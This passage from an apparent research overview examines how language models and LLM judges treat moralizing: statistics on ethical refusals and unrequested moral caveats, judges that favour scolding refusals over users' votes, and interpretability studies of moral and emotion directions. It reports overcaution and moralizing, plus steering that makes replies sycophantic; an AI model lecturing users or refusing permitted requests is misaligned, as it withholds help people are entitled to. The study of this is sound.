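- Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude in 59 percent of cases without the name and 63 percent with it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 63 to 62 percent.

On attitude, random adjectives would have matched 40 percent of the time and the tone of the most upvoted real comment would have matched 68 percent of the time, so the models weren't far from a realistic ceiling. They did worse on tone, where their adjective matched at least one of the top real comments (up to five per article) in only 31 to 36 percent of cases.

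About 22 percent of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 37 percent when it saw only the article, and 22 percent when it had the full description and reasoned step by step. Yet its match with the tone of the real comments fell from 36 to 31 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model got the overall amount of sarcasm right without identifying which articles would provoke it. An assistant could similarly reflect a general dislike of moralizing but fail to predict whether a particular user would mind a remark about her sister.

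The study doesn't measure disapproval of moralizing. Its adjectives include "didactic", "condescending" and "scolding", but GPT-5 was told to describe the author's way of writing, not how others might perceive it. If a comment is labelled "didactic", its author is therefore probably lecturing. A comment such as "Spare us the lecture" would more likely be labelled annoyed or sarcastic, and the label wouldn't show what had annoyed the author.

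### Rating answers that moralize

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs of answers where human annotators disagreed about which was better. In some pairs, both answers refused a request from a collection of potentially harmful prompts. They had an LLM judge pick a winner, then compared refusals with and without a certain feature.

| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
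| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Prescribes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| States flatly that the model can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The comparison doesn't show that the judge rewards scolding, because refusals that criticize the user may also be longer, give reasons or offer advice, and it didn't control for these differences. The annotators had also disagreed about these pairs, so the judge wasn't contradicting a settled human preference. But the judge was notably decisive. In one of the two datasets, it named a winner in 74 percent of the pairs that divided people, about as often as in the pairs where people agreed on a preference (73 percent).

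*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared model judges with users. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. A classifier sorted the answers in 49,938 comparisons into refusals, answers with a caveat and ordinary answers, and labeled each refusal or caveat as ethical ("that may be harmful") or technical ("I lack real-time data"). GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs.

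Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons when users judged them, 31 percent when GPT-4o did and 27 percent when Llama did. These figures exaggerate the gap, because users declared a tie in 41 percent of the comparisons, GPT-4o in only 19 percent and Llama in only 15 percent. The next table, calculated from Pasch's figures, shows how often each type of answer won when ties are excluded.

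| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The gap remains large for ethical refusals and nearly disappears for technical ones. Even after controlling for the answer's length and its similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did.

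The dinner assistant complied and then added a moral remark, so its answer would count as an ethical caveat. Users and judges hardly differed on these caveats. With the same controls, answers with a caveat did about 6 points worse with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. The disagreement between users and judges is therefore mostly about ethical refusals, and it is only weak evidence about lecturing. The classifier recorded why a model held back but not whether it sounded superior. Pasch suggests in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) that ethical refusals annoy users partly because they seem to evaluate the user's intent, but neither study tested that explanation.

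There appears to be no replication from 2026, so these results describe judges now about two years old. Other biases have persisted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found severe biases in most of the judges it tested, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Why a judge can call an answer preachy and still prefer it

Labelling asks whether an answer has a certain property, while scoring asks how good the answer is overall. Preachiness is only one of the things that can affect a score. Suppose that a judge's scores follow a simple rule:

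score = 1 × (gives a reason) + 1.5 × (suggests an alternative) − 0.5 × (is preachy)

A bare "I can't help with that" scores 0. A refusal that gives a reason, suggests an alternative and scolds the user scores 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. The judge could correctly label the second refusal as preachy, deduct half a point and still choose it. The judge would make the same choice if the weight on preachiness were zero or positive, so the choice alone doesn't show which weight it applies. To find out, a researcher would need pairs that differ only in the moralizing, such as the dinner text with and without the line about honesty.

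The instructions also differ. A labelling prompt includes the property's name and often a definition, which made a large difference to the models that Becker and colleagues tested. A scoring prompt may contain only the question of which answer is better, so the judge has to rely on whatever its training rewarded. Pasch argues that developers trained models like GPT-4o to favour cautious, ethical behaviour, and that these models therefore score other models' answers higher for it. This explanation fits the results, but Pasch didn't observe how the developers trained either judge.

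### Training on a judge's ratings

Developers can use a judge's choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high numbers. The standard Bradley–Terry method assumes that the probability of answer A beating answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Rearranging the formula gives r_A − r_B = ln(wins / losses). The refusals with judgemental language had 65 wins and 25 losses, which gives them a reward advantage of ln(65/25) ≈ 0.96. The reward model would learn this advantage whether it came from the criticism or from the helpful content around it. The assistant might then learn to criticize as well as to help.

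The same calculation on Pasch's data gives a different result. Ethical refusals come out about 1.8 below the answers they competed with based on users' votes, 0.8 below based on Llama's choices, and 0.5 below based on GPT-4o's. These are rough estimates because the competing answers varied. They suggest that an assistant trained on GPT-4o's choices would still learn to avoid ethical refusals, but under much weaker pressure than one trained on users' votes. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which training and evaluation both reward ethical refusals, and models' preferences, rather than users', increasingly shape how assistants behave. Pasch doesn't treat users' votes as the correct standard either, since a refusal that annoys an adult may protect a child or meet a legal duty.

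Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single number, so that answers that divide people get a higher variance. In one dataset, the model scored 0.62 at separating divisive pairs of answers from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard Bradley–Terry model scored 0.46. A developer could then remove the divisive pairs or treat them separately. Developers could also score preachiness explicitly with rule-based rewards, which check answers against written rules.

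### What ratings leave open about a model's internal state

A judge that reliably gives moralizing answers lower scores may be following a rubric that tells it to, or responding to surface features such as length or the word "should". It may also be predicting that the user will object (attributed disapproval), or representing moralizing itself as objectionable (operative disapproval). All of these could produce the same scores. A high score for a preachy answer is just as ambiguous, because the judge may have evaluated the moralizing negatively but given other qualities more weight, as in the example with the half-point deduction.

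Behaviour alone therefore doesn't reveal a judge's internal representation, so researchers also have to examine its activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does this for two simpler biases, the effects of an answer's length and position. It uses internal directions in open-weight judges to locate these effects and switch them off. The same approach could test whether a direction for moralizing changes a judge's scores when the rest of the answer stays the same.

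## How moral content is encoded in a model's activations

Researchers have searched models' activations for morality much more than for moralizing. The two most detailed searches, both from 2026, use moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. According to the theory, people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Lying to one's sister could count as a small harm, as cheating or as disloyalty, which the theory treats as different objections. Rival accounts trace all these objections to a single concern with harm.

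### Directions for moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of the foundations (all but liberty) in 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and form seven pairs. Each pair has a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer trained further to follow instructions.

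The researchers started from one-sentence scenes that psychologists use in experiments, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and human experts reviewed them. This gave 1,325 scenes, with more than 200 for each moral foundation and for a control category in which somebody breaks a social convention. People who rated a sample judged the behavior in the original and generated scenes about equally wrong (3.45 and 3.31 out of 5).

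Yu and colleagues computed a vector for each foundation by recording the activations at the last token of each scene and subtracting the average for social-norm scenes from the average for the foundation's scenes. Both kinds of scene describe misbehaviour in a sentence of similar length, so the subtraction should remove much of what they have in common.

To compare these vectors with human judgement, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation. They gave a model only the text of each post and projected its activation onto the foundation's vector. If a vector captures care, posts labelled "care" should lie further along it than posts in a non-moral comparison group. They measured the gap with a standardized Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's projections would have to move to match the other group's, in units of the spread within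 the groups.

In the base models, the distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across the 35 combinations of model and foundation. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). These gaps are modest. For authority, in the median base model, a randomly chosen labelled post projected further than a randomly chosen comparison post about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figures come from whichever layer separated the groups best, so they overstate the separation in a typical layer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers. The activations contain some information about the foundations, but the vectors would classify individual posts poorly.

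Base models already have these directions, so the directions must come mostly from predicting text. Further training strengthened some and weakened others, depending on the model family. It raised the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models while they answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate statements on a five-point scale. They pushed activations at the chosen layer in either direction by up to 20 percent of their typical length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation changed roughly in proportion to the push. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.41 in the base version and 1.42 in the instruction-trained one, so a 20 percent push changed the ratings by about 0.08 and 0.28 points. For Mistral 7B, the same calculation gives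 0.03 and 0.52 points. Further training instead made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which were available for four of the models. For each foundation, they picked the ten features whose directions were closest to its vector. In one Llama model, the features for care divided into descriptions of physical suffering and descriptions of emotional distress. Steering with the ten features together had a larger effect than steering with the vector in 17 of 20 comparisons, but it lowered one model's score on the knowledge test by up to 3.5 points.

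Some of the effects carried over to other questionnaires. Steering models towards care and away from authority moved answers about general values in the predicted direction in 76 percent of cases, but moved answers about political views that way in only 4 of 14 models. All of these tests measure the opinions a model endorses on a questionnaire, so a model steered towards care might rate compassion more highly and still send the user her dinner text without comment.

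### What the directions have in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the directions for different moral foundations relate to one another. A model might have a single "this is moral" direction for all six foundations, six unrelated directions, or something in between.

Reblitz-Richardson ran the main experiments on two base models from the research institute Ai2, OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, and used the larger OLMo-2 7B to check the effect of scale. For each moral foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar topics, lengths and structures. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs to find a direction that separates moral sentences from neutral ones.

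The probes were nearly perfect at telling the moral sentences from the neutral ones, but each had only 16 test sentences. Even a score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. The more informative result is the angle between the directions, which Reblitz-Richardson measured by its cosine:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (|u| |w|)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, the toy sermon direction (3, 4) has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the direction (1, 0). Each of OLMo-2 1B's activations has 2,048 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

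In the middle of the network, the 15 pairs of foundation directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Every pair was positive. The directions were therefore far from identical but leaned the same way. To see what 0.26 means, suppose that each direction consists of a shared part s and a part r of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

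u(care) = √0.26 s + √0.74 r(care)

u(fairness) = √0.26 s + √0.74 r(fairness)

When the two directions are multiplied, only the shared part contributes, giving √0.26 × √0.26 = 0.26. In this simplified picture, about a quarter of each direction (by squared length) is common to all six foundations, and the rest is specific to that foundation.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, or about 89 degrees, so they shared almost nothing. The probes for these concepts were just as accurate, so probe failure can't explain the low cosine.

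The cosine similarity between two concept directions depends heavily on the comparison texts. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all six non-moral concepts with the same pool of 40 neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral directions. Subtracting the same neutral average from each direction was enough by itself to make them look alike. The moral directions avoid this problem because each moral sentence is paired with its own matched neutral sentence.

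Another weakness of the comparison is that tense and topic have no obvious connection, whereas the foundations are all kinds of morality. Directions for six kinds of illness might also share a component. The figure of 0.013 therefore shows that the method doesn't create a shared component for unrelated concepts, but it doesn't show that moral concepts share more than other related concepts do.

The directions also depend on the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the psychologists' original scenes. The new care direction had a cosine of only 0.19 with the old one, and the other foundations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. In the dataset used for the old directions, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at another layer. With only five scenes per foundation, the new directions were bound to be noisy, so the low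 cosines don't show that the two datasets captured different concepts. But they are a good reason not to treat any one vector as *the* care direction in a model.

Neither study found the split that the theory predicts between care and fairness, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. Yu and colleagues found fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the split, but with six foundations the statistical test was too weak to rule it out.

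### Moral, or merely emotional?

Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and their neutral counterparts usually aren't, so the shared component could represent emotional charge rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and suggests a control that would help settle the question by using matched pairs in the same way to build directions for positive and negative feelings without moral content. That control has not been run. The sentiment probe can't replace it, because the 0.013 figure measures similarity among the six non-moral concepts, not between the moral directions and sentiment.

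The distinction between moral content and emotional charge matters for moralizing because a sermon and an annoyed reply to it are both emotionally charged. A direction for emotional charge would respond less to "Honesty matters in families" than to "I didn't want a sermon", although only the first sentence mentions a moral value.

Yu and colleagues checked the sentiment of their scenes using a program called VADER. The moral scenes were not uniformly more negative than the social-norm scenes: loyalty averaged +0.21 on VADER's scale from −1 to 1, authority −0.19 and social norms +0.01. This makes it unlikely that all five vectors are simply directions for negative wording. But VADER relies largely on a list of words with fixed scores, so it can't measure how upsetting a scene is. For example, the word "laughing" probably makes it score the scene at the school play as cheerful.

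Some of the features that Yu and colleagues found for care seem to respond to suffering whether or not anyone is to blame. One is labeled "Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity". Its sample text describes rabbits dying of a parasitic infestation, and nobody in it has done anything wrong.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that moral value can also affect models' judgements that have nothing to do with morality. They asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10. Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which is grammatical, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages. The same model rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to wrongdoing.

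Cho and colleagues then built a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for harmful actions from that for virtuous ones. When they reversed the activations along this direction, the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, so the moral direction had evidently been interfering with the ratings. Their other checks suggested that sentiment didn't explain the link between morality and price, which is some evidence against the purely emotional reading. But the result doesn't replace the missing control, because their direction separates good conduct from bad, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's directions separate moral sentences from neutral ones. The larger closed models they tested showed no such confusion about grammar, though several still linked morality and price.

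Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to separate morality from related kinds of judgment in attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child, and one etiquette pair contrasts a guest greeting the host of a party with a guest avoiding the host. Other pairs concern prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

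For each of 14 models, the researchers had found the ten attention heads most closely tied to moral verdicts. To measure a head's effect, they ran the worse phrase through the model, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. If the ten heads specifically handled moral content, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on other pairs. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". The heads were just as important for deciding that avoiding one's host is bad as for deciding that mocking a child is bad. Without the word "morally", they mattered equally for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person.

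The heads are necessary as well as general. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39 percent on an independent set of ethical scenarios, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent.

If "preachy" is a judgement of conduct, as its use in English suggests, a model probably forms it with the same attention heads it uses to judge a lie. In the dinner conversation, activity in those heads would show that the model is evaluating something, but not whether it is evaluating the user's excuse, the assistant's remark about it, or both.

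Models also represent which standard applies. When Liga and colleagues had models complete a phrase containing "is a matter of", the models chose the same standard as the annotators for 81 to 92 percent of prompts. But this information had little influence on the models' verdicts. In seven of eight models, removing the direction that carried it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent.

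### Moral topic and moralizing manner

Even a direction that was purely moral would not be a direction for moralizing. "This concerns fairness" describes the topic of a text. "This speaker is moralizing" describes what someone does with the topic, and "that is unwelcome" describes how someone else takes it. Consider three sentences about a restaurant bill:

- "The two of them split the bill evenly, though one had eaten twice as much."
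- "You really ought to pay for what you ate."
- "I asked you to add up the bill, not to tell me what's fair."

All three concern fairness, so a good fairness direction should respond to each of them. Only the second moralizes, and only the third objects to moralizing. (The third could even produce the strongest response, because it contains the word "fair".)

The way researchers built the existing directions makes this gap hard to avoid. Yu and colleagues' scenes describe what people do, in the voice of an observer, and Reblitz-Richardson's pairs contrast moral statements with neutral ones. Neither design compares a speaker who moralizes with one who mentions the same issue without moralizing, or a listener who objects with one who doesn't.

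A topic direction would be a poor detector of moralizing, even though people who moralize usually mention morality. In the larger part of Becker and colleagues' corpus, every passage contains a word that tends to signal morality, but only 18 percent moralize. A detector that flagged every passage because of its topic would be wrong more than four times out of five. It would also tend to miss moral pressure that is entirely implicit, as in "Are you sure you want to send this?"

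Researchers also can't assume that a direction for moralizing would be a mixture of the foundation directions. Reblitz-Richardson tested a related idea with dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. On average, the two relevant foundation directions accounted for only about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. The rest may represent the conflict itself, or just the dilemmas' story-like form. Similarly, a direction for moralizing may not be the sum of the directions for a moral concern and a speaker.

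Sparse autoencoders could in principle find moralizing without anyone looking for it. But their features need labels, which usually come from a language model that has seen some of the texts that activate each feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, lists one in the small older model GPT-2 with the automatic label "concepts related to morality and ethical considerations". When active, this feature makes words and word endings such as "istic", "izing", "hazard", "compass" and "indignation" more likely. All of these naturally follow "moral", as in "moralistic" and "moral hazard", so the feature probably responds to the word itself. If so, it would also be active in texts that don't moralize, such as an explanation of "moral hazard", the insurance term for the risks that people take when someone else will pay.

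Other labels have the same limitation. Neuronpedia labels two more GPT-2 features "words related to morality" and "phrases related to values, morals, and consequences". It labels a Gemma-2B feature as references to "sin" and related notions of moral judgment. A sermon, a history of theology and a complaint about a sermon might all activate the Gemma-2B feature.

Liga and colleagues tested whether features like these depend on a prompt's topic or its wording. They took 91 features in Llama 3.2 1B that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones and changed the last word of the prompts.

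| Prompts | Ending | Average activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | their usual neutral phrase | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

The features were almost absent from moral prompts that lacked the word "morally" but present in neutral prompts that contained it. A researcher who read only the texts that activated them might well have labelled them "moral judgement".

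Yu and colleagues' labels come closer to manner. GPT-5.1 wrote them from short excerpts of web pages, with instructions to describe the topic, style or social behaviour before considering a moral foundation, and human reviewers checked the results. Several of the labels describe a way of speaking:

| Label | Foundation assigned | Sample text | Does the sample moralize? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
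| Authoritative advice responses | Authority | Advice to the parent of an advanced child | Not visibly |
| Polite, expert-style, authoritative explanatory answers to questions | Authority | Tips on clutter for someone who asked for suggestions | No |
| Teacher-like evaluative feedback and instructions | Authority | "Child labor has no place in the production of …" | Yes |
| Moralized positivity vs negativity in life | Fairness | A warning that selfishness brings its own punishment | Yes |

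Single, shortened samples like these can't establish what a feature represents, but the labels don't closely match the moralizing in them. The sample about child labour takes a moral position, but its label mentions only a teacherly tone. The person with the clutter had invited the advice, and the label doesn't indicate whether the feature would respond equally to unwanted advice.

GPT-5.1 also filled in a form for each feature, with fields for the foundation and for whether the text concerned virtue or vice. The form had no field for who was addressing whom or how the listener reacted. The free description could have mentioned a listener's irritation, but the search selected features for their closeness to a foundation vector. It would have missed a feature for annoyance at being preached to if that feature wasn't close to one.

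## How attitudes are encoded, and whose they are

Annoyance at being preached to is an attitude, so unlike a moral topic, it always belongs to someone. If a model encodes annoyance during the dinner conversation, it could be the user's annoyance at the remark about honesty, the assistant's at the user's complaint, or the sister's at losing a dinner guest. The most detailed evidence on how models encode attitudes, and whose attitudes they encode, comes from the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each emotion vector is the direction they computed for one emotion word.

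### Extracting and checking an emotion vector

Claude wrote the stories used to derive the vectors. The researchers combined 171 emotion words with 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review, and had the model write 12 stories for each combination. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about an annoyed character had to show the annoyance through gestures, tone and thoughts. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended emotion came across.

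To clean the vectors that they got by averaging and subtracting, they had Claude write emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions along which these varied. Removing such a direction p (of length 1) from a vector v takes one subtraction:

v′ = v − (v · p) p

The researchers cleaned the vectors by removing enough directions to account for half of the variance in the neutral dialogues. For example, if v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along p = (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 4). The cleaning made the readings less noisy from token to token, though the main findings also held without it.

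Several checks suggest that the vectors track emotions and not just vocabulary:

- The researchers multiplied each vector by the matrix that a model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. The "angry" vector most favoured tokens such as "anger", "rage" and "fury", although the instructions had kept such words out of the stories.
- They wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work was meant to evoke anger, for example, and one about a forgotten birthday guilt. The matching vectors generally stood out.
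- They changed only a number in a sentence. As the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active.

Steering with the vectors also changed which activities the model preferred, and could make its replies more sycophantic or harsher. Of the 64 activities in the preference experiment, the closest to being criticized for moralizing was being criticized for a response the assistant had thought was good. Without steering, that activity had an Elo rating of 1385, about the same as formatting data into tables (1374).

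### Valence, arousal and the words for irritation

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the 171 vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it. The first line accounted for about a quarter of the variance and ran from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second roughly matched arousal, or intensity. For the 45 of these emotions that people had rated in an older psychological study, the model's valence line correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and its arousal line with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

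The researchers didn't find this surprising, since word meanings alone might produce a similar pattern. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that they partly do. In Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, the fixed list of numbers that the model assigns to each token before any layer processes it gave correlations of 0.48 for valence and only 0.18 for arousal.

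Disapproval of moralizing should lie towards the negative end of the valence line, but so should grief and fear. Sofroniew and colleagues provide a more informative grouping by sorting the vectors into ten clusters. One cluster of 25 vectors included "annoyed", "irritated", "exasperated", "resentful", "indignant", "insulted", "contemptuous", "scornful" and "hostile". Most of the feelings that a lecture might provoke are therefore close together in the model, along with "stubborn" and "skeptical".

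Separating irritation from contempt would be useful, because a listener can be irritated by a lecture and still respect the lecturer. Hollowell found separate clusters for contempt and anger in Gemma. But this may not be a stable difference between the models, since many emotions changed cluster when the same procedure started from a different random point.

No word on the list means "preached at", "patronized", "judged", "preachy" or "condescending". The vectors are therefore relevant mainly if "preachy" is a report of the listener's irritation, and much less so if it is a judgment of the speaker's conduct, which is the reading that fits English usage best.

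### The user's emotion and the assistant's reply

In most conversations, a user's mood and a suitable reply have a similar emotional tone, so it is hard to tell which one a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, a user cheerfully dismisses chest pains, and in another, a user says AI makes him nervous. They measured the vectors at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and again at the last token before the assistant's reply.

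The two sets of readings had a correlation of only 0.11. If the vectors recorded the conversation's general mood, the readings should have been much more alike. The researchers then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the vectors there. The readings just before the reply predicted those in the reply well (a correlation of 0.87), and better than the readings from the user's message did (0.59). Squaring these correlations shows that they account for about 76 and 35 percent of the variation, respectively.

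These numbers are not very precise, because they rest on eight messages. They are also at the limit of what is arithmetically possible for a single set of measurements, because if two of the correlations are 0.11 and 0.87, the third can't exceed 0.59. They may therefore come from slightly different selections of data. But the broad result, that the model's activations just before it replies reflect the tone of the coming reply more than the tone of the message it has received, doesn't depend on the exact values.

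One of the eight messages comes close to a complaint about lecturing. The user writes that the last response was "completely unhelpful" and a waste of time, and asks what the assistant thinks. Between the end of the message and the start of the reply, the "loving" vector becomes more active, as it does for all eight messages. The researchers also note that the model prepares to express calm when a user criticizes it. The reply begins "I appreciate you being direct with me" and says the user is right to call this out.

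The message "I only asked for a text, I didn't want a sermon" might well produce the same sequence, in which the model represents the user's irritation, prepares a calm and warm reply, and then concedes the point. But that user would be complaining about an earlier response, and the published message had none. The model therefore agreed with the criticism without an answer to compare it with. The experiment shows how the model handles an annoyed user, and the results would look much the same whether the user objected to a sermon, a factual error or a slow reply.

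Readings from the user's message are evidence about attributed disapproval, the dislike a model ascribes to someone in the text. Readings from just before the reply show the tone the model is about to use. Operative disapproval would make the assistant less likely to moralize. It would have to be active earlier, when the assistant was about to add its remark about honesty and nobody had complained yet. None of the eight messages tests that moment.

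### Separate directions for the two speakers

To separate the speakers more directly, Sofroniew and colleagues also had a model write dialogues in which the user's and the assistant's emotions were set independently, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they computed one vector for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was.

The vector for the user's anger during the user's turn was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. The vectors for the other party's anger also resembled each other, but the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other party's. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two people with generic names. The model thus appears to encode "the current speaker is angry" and "the other party is angry"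 separately, and to reuse both for any pair of speakers.

The original vectors, computed from stories, are closer to the vectors for the current speaker. A researcher who used only the original vectors could therefore detect the dinner user's annoyance while she was complaining but miss it during the assistant's reply, when the model would encode it along a different direction.

The direction for the other party's emotion also seems to include the speaker's reaction to that emotion. The current-speaker vectors closest to "the other one is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. When the researchers steered with "the other one is angry" after a plain greeting, the model said it understood that the user was upset and apologized. The reaction can be less gentle, as with "the other one is nervous", whose closest vectors were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated".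 A strong signal for the user's annoyance during a reply might therefore partly reflect the assistant's readiness to apologize.

### Local emotions and lasting ones

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than keeping a running record of anyone's mood. Early layers mostly respond to the connotations of the current words, and later layers take in the context. For instance, when a user says she is *not* feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion still responds in the early layers but falls to near zero in the later ones. "I'm not annoyed, but I only asked for a text" should therefore be represented differently from "I'm annoyed", whether or not the denial is sincere.

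The model can also link each emotion to the person who feels it. In 16 passages about two people with different emotions, a later mention of one person reactivated the representation of that person's emotion in the later layers, while activation for the other person's emotion stayed low.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if the model does represent a lasting mood, it may do so in a way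 that no single direction captures, or it may store the information with earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed.

Suppose the dinner user complains about the sermon and then asks for a lasagne recipe. The "annoyed" vector may be inactive while the model writes the list of ingredients. When a comment on the ethics of eating beef becomes a likely continuation, the model can still attend to her earlier complaint. An inactive vector at one point in a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the information about what the user dislikes.

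The emotion vectors differ from human emotions in their effects. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that emotions in living things reorganize attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and finds that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. A person who is fed up with being lectured stays alert for the next lecture, but the emotion vectors are not evidence that a model does the same.

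### Who is to blame

Feeling irritated at a lecture involves holding someone else responsible. In cognitive appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people assess events, this is one of several assessments that distinguish anger from sadness or guilt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models encode such assessments, using 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writers had reported which of 13 emotions they felt and rated each event on 23 scales, including how pleasant it was, how much they had caused it and how much someone else had.

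The researchers had models name the emotion that each description implied. For the smallest one, Llama 3.2 1B, they trained linear probes to predict the authors' ratings from the activations and used the probes' directions for steering. Since the ratings overlap (people tend to find it unpleasant when someone else causes a problem), they first removed from each direction v whatever it shared with the others:

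z = v − Pv

Pv is the part of v that a combination of the other directions can reproduce. The remainder, z, should represent, for example, someone else's responsibility separately from unpleasantness. The researchers then added z to the activations at a chosen strength.

Increasing someone else's responsibility in this way at layer 9 of 16 made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it led to more "guilt" answers. According to the theory, an event that is both unpleasant and someone else's doing should produce anger, and pushing along both directions together had that effect. The same pushes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in late ones.

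This is a modest test. A very small model chose one word to label an emotion, and Tak and colleagues analysed only descriptions where the model had originally agreed with the author. They caution that the assessments may only correlate with emotions in the model, or that the emotions may influence the assessments rather than the reverse.

Even so, a general "annoyed" vector leaves out responsibility, which is part of disapproval. In the dinner conversation, a representation of responsibility would link the user's irritation to the assistant. But it wouldn't show what the assistant had done, since the assistant would be just as responsible for an unrequested list of flu symptoms as for the line about honesty.

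### Replications and a rival explanation

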